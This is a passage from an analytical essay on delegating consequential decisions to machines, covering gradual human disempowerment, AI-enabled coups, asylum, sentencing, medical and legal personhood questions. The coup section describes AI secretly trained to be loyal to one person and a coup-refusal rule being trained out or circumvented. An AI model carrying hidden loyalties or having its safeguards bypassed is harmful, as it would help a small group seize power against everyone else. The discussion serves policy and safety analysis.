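3. These systems already reward some outcomes that are bad for people, and AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
4. A loss of influence in one system makes it harder to keep influence in the others, since a company with more money can also shape laws and opinions.
5. People could therefore end up unable to command resources or affect outcomes, and unable to reverse this.

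The second step depends on how much societies currently need people. Kulveit and colleagues note that wages have made up around 60 percent of American economic output for over a century, and that consumer spending is around 70 percent. A government that taxes workers has to keep them reasonably healthy, educated and willing to cooperate. A government funded mainly by taxes on AI companies would have less reason to. People might not notice at first, because they could grow richer while their share of economic power shrank.

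This result can come about without anyone wanting it. Suppose a tax office lets software decide whom to audit, because anyone audited unfairly can appeal to a tribunal. The tribunal later automates most appeals because a ministry can review them, and the ministry automates its reviews because voters can replace the minister. Each decision was reasonable when it was made, because people were still in charge somewhere else. But a taxpayer who complains now gets an answer from one program after another, and voters may not know enough about the pattern to object.

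Keeping a person in every office might not prevent this. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI models in practice, argues that people will compete against teams of humans and AI before they compete against AI alone. If those teams win because they are more efficient, but their work reflects their human members' values less and less, important work may move away from what people want even while people still do some of it.

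How worrying this is depends on whether people could reverse it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost their influence and will never have a realistic way to restore it. Dependence on machines or temporary delegation doesn't qualify. By this standard, the taxpayers in the example are not permanently disempowered, because they could still elect a government that hired people to hear appeals.

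*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) suggests how they could lose that option. Institutions come to see human deliberation as slow and expensive, so they delegate more. People then lose the ability to do the work, and eventually can't challenge the results. The process resembles military lock-in, except that it affects a whole society. This process is plausible for skilled work such as judging appeals. But the claim that people would entirely lose the capacity to object is a prediction about AI far more capable than today's, and no evidence can yet confirm it.

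The sociological objection is that people fight back. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticizes *Gradual Disempowerment* and similar scenarios for including only feedback that makes things worse and leaving out protests, political movements and other reactions that could slow or reverse the process. He borrows the historian Alex Roland's idea that technology opens a door but people decide whether to walk through it. He expects the anticipation of powerful AI to cause serious social conflict, possibly before such AI exists.

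Kulveit and colleagues do consider whether people would notice the process and coordinate to stop it. They answer that companies with a growing share of economic power would use that power to influence policy and public opinion. The companies may try, but they wouldn't necessarily succeed. Jedlička is right that societies seldom accept large changes quietly, and the autonomous weapons debate is an example of resistance. But 163 states have now voted for negotiations on rules, and that hasn't stopped anyone from building the weapons. Jedlička also lists lock-in among the forces that shape how societies adopt technology, so he can't assume that opposition will come early enough.

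Researchers could help resolve this disagreement by studying cases in which an institution automated decisions and people later tried to regain control of them. They would first have to agree on what counts as a loss of influence. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* calls for a formal definition even for the narrower military case, and suggests that statistical monitoring over time might detect the loss before its worst effects occur.

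Kulveit and colleagues admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing gradual disempowerment. In the meantime, their argument supports a modest rule that an institution shouldn't justify automating a decision by saying people can appeal to another institution, if that institution is about to automate its appeals. Somebody also has to keep track of which decisions people still make, because no single office can see the whole chain of decisions.

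### Soldiers and officials who could refuse a coup

A deliberate seizure of power is easier to imagine. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could remove an old obstacle to one:

1. A leader who wants to seize power illegally has needed many people to cooperate, including soldiers and officials.
2. These people can refuse, and the leader has to worry that they will.
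3. Sufficiently capable AI could do their work, and its builders could make it loyal to one person.
4. A small group could then take power even if almost everyone else opposed it.

The loyalty could be open, as when a head of state orders an army of machines that obey only him. It could also be secret, if someone at an AI company trained it into a model that the government later adopted. Davidson and colleagues add that a small group with exclusive access to the best AI could use it to plan the coup and develop weapons.

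Recent history supports the second step. In December 2024, the South Korean president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the parliament. Legislators got inside and voted 190 to 0 to end martial law. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office the following April, it credited the vote in part to soldiers and police who had carried out their orders half-heartedly. Autonomous machines under Yoon's control might have sealed the building within minutes.

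But soldiers also carry out most coups. The political scientists Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne counted 457 attempts between 1950 and 2010, about half of them successful. Machines that reliably obeyed the law could make it harder for colonels to take over a capital, since the colonels could no longer count on their troops' personal loyalty. Whether an automated army would make a coup more likely depends on who controls the machines.

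The obvious remedy is to build machines that refuse to help anyone seize power illegitimately. Davidson and colleagues recommend this, along with tests for hidden loyalties and a ban on any one person controlling too many military systems. Anthropic adopted the idea in its 2026 constitution, which notes that illegitimate seizures of power have traditionally needed many people's help. The constitution asks Claude to refuse such help, even to Anthropic, as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters.

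This is a good rule for a widely used model, but it doesn't fully replace human refusal, because copies of a model share the same training and faults. If the refusal holds, no copy will help, which is more than any human army could promise, but all of them may help if someone secretly trains the refusal out or finds a way around it. Anthropic could also remove it from a future model, and the company's dispute with the Pentagon shows that governments may not want to buy systems that can decline an order.

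People who refuse to cooperate with a coup protect everybody's ability to choose their government, and a successful coup could be very hard to undo if the new rulers no longer need anyone's cooperation. Irreversibility therefore adds to the case for giving several people the power to stop the machines, the same safeguard that the conscience argument supported in war. Machines could still make many ordinary decisions.

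### Life, liberty and force

Pope Leo extended his argument beyond war on 30 October 2026, in an address to AI experts at the Vatican. In the official Italian text, *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita (30 ottobre 2026)*, he says that certain decisions must never be delegated. His examples are entering a person on a list of suspects or in a border-control database, which risks reducing that person to a piece of data. He also says that decisions about human life, liberty and the use of force must always remain under effective, informed and responsible human control.

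UA.News' *Pope Leo XIV urges human control over AI weapons and borders*, which relays an English report by the Italian agency ANSA, has "target list" where the Italian text has a list of suspects. The difference matters because "target list" suggests an army rather than the police.

The encyclical's rule in paragraph 198 covers lethal or otherwise irreversible decisions. A wrong entry in a border database is usually correctable, so the October address must rest on something other than irreversibility, and the remark about data suggests a version of the dignity argument. Leo's wording also leaves some doubt about whether a person must make these decisions. A ban on delegating them would require that, but if they only have to stay under human control, software could make them while a person supervised.

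#### Asylum

The European Union's data protection law already gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects. It has exceptions for contracts, consent and cases where a national law allows automation. In the first two cases, people can still ask for a human to intervene, give their own view and contest the result, and national laws that allow automation must contain suitable safeguards. European regulators say that a decision still counts as automated if a person merely rubber-stamps it. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a bank relies heavily on it to refuse a loan.

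The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds duties for software it classes as high-risk, including tools that help officials assess asylum claims and tools that help judges apply the law. The people overseeing these tools must be able to understand the tools' limits, watch for automation bias, disregard or reverse the output, and stop the system. An amending law has postponed these duties for asylum offices and courts until December 2027. Camara (2026), in *EU Says Pope Leo's AI Vision Mirrors Europe's Own Rules*, reports that the EU sees the encyclical as echoing values in its technology laws. The two are similar on civilian decisions, but the AI Act exempts military systems, the encyclical's clearest target.

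A right to human review works best when the first decision can be reversed. An official can grant a wrongly refused asylum claim on appeal if the applicant is still in the country, but the appeal is useless if the state has already sent her back to people who intend to kill her. *Jabari v. Turkey* (2000) concerned an Iranian woman who feared being stoned for adultery if deported. The European Court of Human Rights held that, because such harm would be irreversible, states must examine the risk rigorously and be able to suspend the deportation.

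Turkey had refused to consider Jabari's asylum claim because she missed a five-day deadline, and the Court criticised the "automatic and mechanical application" of that limit. Officials applied it without any software. Putting a person in charge doesn't guarantee judgement if the rules forbid that person to use any. In asylum cases, the irreversibility argument supports delaying deportation, and the inhumanity argument supports having a person hear the applicant's reasons. A state could delay deportation and still deny the applicant that hearing.

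#### Sentencing and bail

The objection that a machine leaves its victim with nobody to appeal to is strongest in a criminal court, where the defendant has a right to an answer. A judge may also show mercy for a reason no legislature thought of. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Supreme Court of Wisconsin let judges consider a commercial program's estimate of a defendant's risk of reoffending, but said that the score must not determine the sentence.

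Some defendants would nevertheless do better with software, and those jailed because a judge misjudged them have little reason to value a human decision. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Jon Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) used past cases from New York City to simulate decisions about whom to jail before trial. They estimated that following an algorithm could have cut the number of people in jail by up to 42 percent without increasing crime. They assumed that judges wanted only to prevent crime and missed court dates.

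Courts can get much of this benefit without delegating the decision. A judge could see the prediction, hear the defendant, and give reasons for departing from the software. There is usually time for this, and a higher court can correct many mistakes. So courts can keep human judges without accepting many more errors, which might not be possible in war. If judges ignored good predictions and kept jailing people needlessly, a legislature could let software release low-risk defendants automatically while leaving every decision to jail someone to a judge. A defendant's plea doesn't need to be heard before release, although the victims of a mistaken release could reasonably disagree.

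#### Withdrawing treatment

Stopping life support raises both concerns. The patient's death is irreversible, and the decision depends on what she would have wanted and how much suffering is worth enduring. Mistakes are also hard to detect. Suppose software predicts that a comatose patient won't wake up, and the hospital therefore stops treatment. Her death seems to confirm the prediction, and nobody learns that she might have recovered. If the hospital then trains the software on her case, its next prediction may be more confident but no more accurate.

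Relatives aren't very good at these decisions either. A review of studies by David Shalowitz and colleagues (2006) found that people correctly guessed what treatment a relative would want about 68 percent of the time. Software that had learned the patient's values from her own writing might do better. The family would have good reason to consult it, but not to let it act, because they usually have hours or days to decide and can tell the doctors things she never wrote down. Unless treatment causes her serious pain, it is also worth continuing a little longer, because the family can still stop it later.

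#### Responsibility without a person

Leo also opposed giving AI systems rights or legal personhood, arguing that this could hide human responsibility and leave injured people facing a "faceless entity". Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues take nearly the opposite view in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025). They imagine an agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running after its owner dies. If it harms somebody, there may be no person to sue. Maritime law dealt with a similar problem by letting courts seize and sell a ship whose owner couldn't be found, and Leibo and colleagues suggest that courts could likewise seize an agent's money.

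This could help people cheated by an ownerless agent, and it doesn't require anyone to believe the agent is conscious. It is less useful for asylum or sentencing, where the state can always be held responsible for its decisions and might use the machine's legal status to avoid that responsibility. Seizing a machine's bank account also doesn't make up for the lack of judgement before an irreversible harm.

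### Emergency brakes and implanted defibrillators

Wiener mentioned a driver who reacts too slowly and hits a wall. An automatic emergency brake deals with this by removing the driver from the decision. If its sensors detect an imminent collision and she doesn't stop the car, the brake does. The EU has required such brakes in all new cars since July 2024. Jessica Cicchino of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (2017) found that cars with automatic braking and a collision warning ran into the vehicle ahead about half as often as cars with neither.

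An implanted defibrillator monitors a patient's heart and gives it an electric shock if the rhythm becomes deadly. Arthur Moss and colleagues (2002) tested the device in a trial of 1,232 people whose hearts had been damaged by earlier heart attacks. Over an average of 20 months, 14.2 percent of those with a defibrillator died, compared with 19.8 percent of those without one. A later analysis of the trial found that about one in nine patients with the device had received at least one shock they didn't need.

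Automatic car brakes and defibrillators make life-and-death decisions, and some of their mistakes can't be undone. A brake that stops a car for no reason can cause a fatal rear-end collision, and a patient can die if a defibrillator fails to recognise a deadly heart rhythm. Read literally, a ban on entrusting irreversible decisions to machines would forbid both devices. Hardly anybody wants that, so defenders of the ban have to explain how weapons are different.

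| System | If it acts by mistake | If it wrongly does nothing | Does it act in order to harm someone? | Is there time for a person to decide? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency brake | Usually a jolt, occasionally a crash | A collision | No | No |
| Implanted defibrillator | A painful shock, seldom worse | The patient dies within minutes | No | No |
| Weapon that hunts enemy fighters | An innocent person dies | A fighter survives and may kill later | Yes | Often |
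| Software that ends life support | A patient who might have recovered dies | Treatment continues, perhaps painfully | No, but it expects her to die | Yes |

When it is unclear whether a system should act, the risk of irreversible harm is, on average, a reason for an automatic brake to act but for a weapon to hold fire. A brake or a defibrillator that acts wrongly usually does small and temporary harm, whereas waiting for a person to decide would often be fatal. A weapon that fires wrongly kills somebody, and holding fire is often harmless, although a fighter who survives may attack a village the next day.

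Whether an automated action is inhuman depends on its purpose. An automatic brake isn't meant to hurt anyone, so the people who install it don't have to decide that there is enough reason to kill the person in the car behind. A cardiologist who implants a defibrillator has already judged that the patient should receive a shock whenever her heart stops pumping properly, and that judgement covers nearly every case in which the device should act. If she is dying of something else and no longer wants the shocks, a doctor can switch it off. An officer who sends an autonomous weapon into a crowded town has made no such judgement about the people it will select.

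Consent only partly explains why such systems are acceptable. The heart patient agreed to her implant, which makes it easier to justify, but the driver behind a car with automatic brakes never agreed to share the road with them. The brakes are still acceptable because they make almost everyone safer and don't pick out anyone to harm.

If an automated car swerved away from five pedestrians and killed one person on the pavement, it might reduce the number of deaths, as automatic braking does, but it would be selecting somebody to die. A German government commission on automated driving concluded in 2017 that software must not choose victims by personal features such as age, and that those involved in creating the risk must not sacrifice people who aren't involved. It thought that programming a car to reduce injuries in general might be justifiable.

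A sentry gun that shoots a man who appears to be running towards a crowd with a bomb may have to act as quickly as the brake, and could save as many lives. Someone who cares only about irreversibility should judge the gun as they would judge the brake, by comparing the harm from acting wrongly with the harm from wrongly failing to act. Someone who accepts the inhumanity argument will also ask whether a person has judged that there is enough reason to kill the man, because he may be a father running to find his child.
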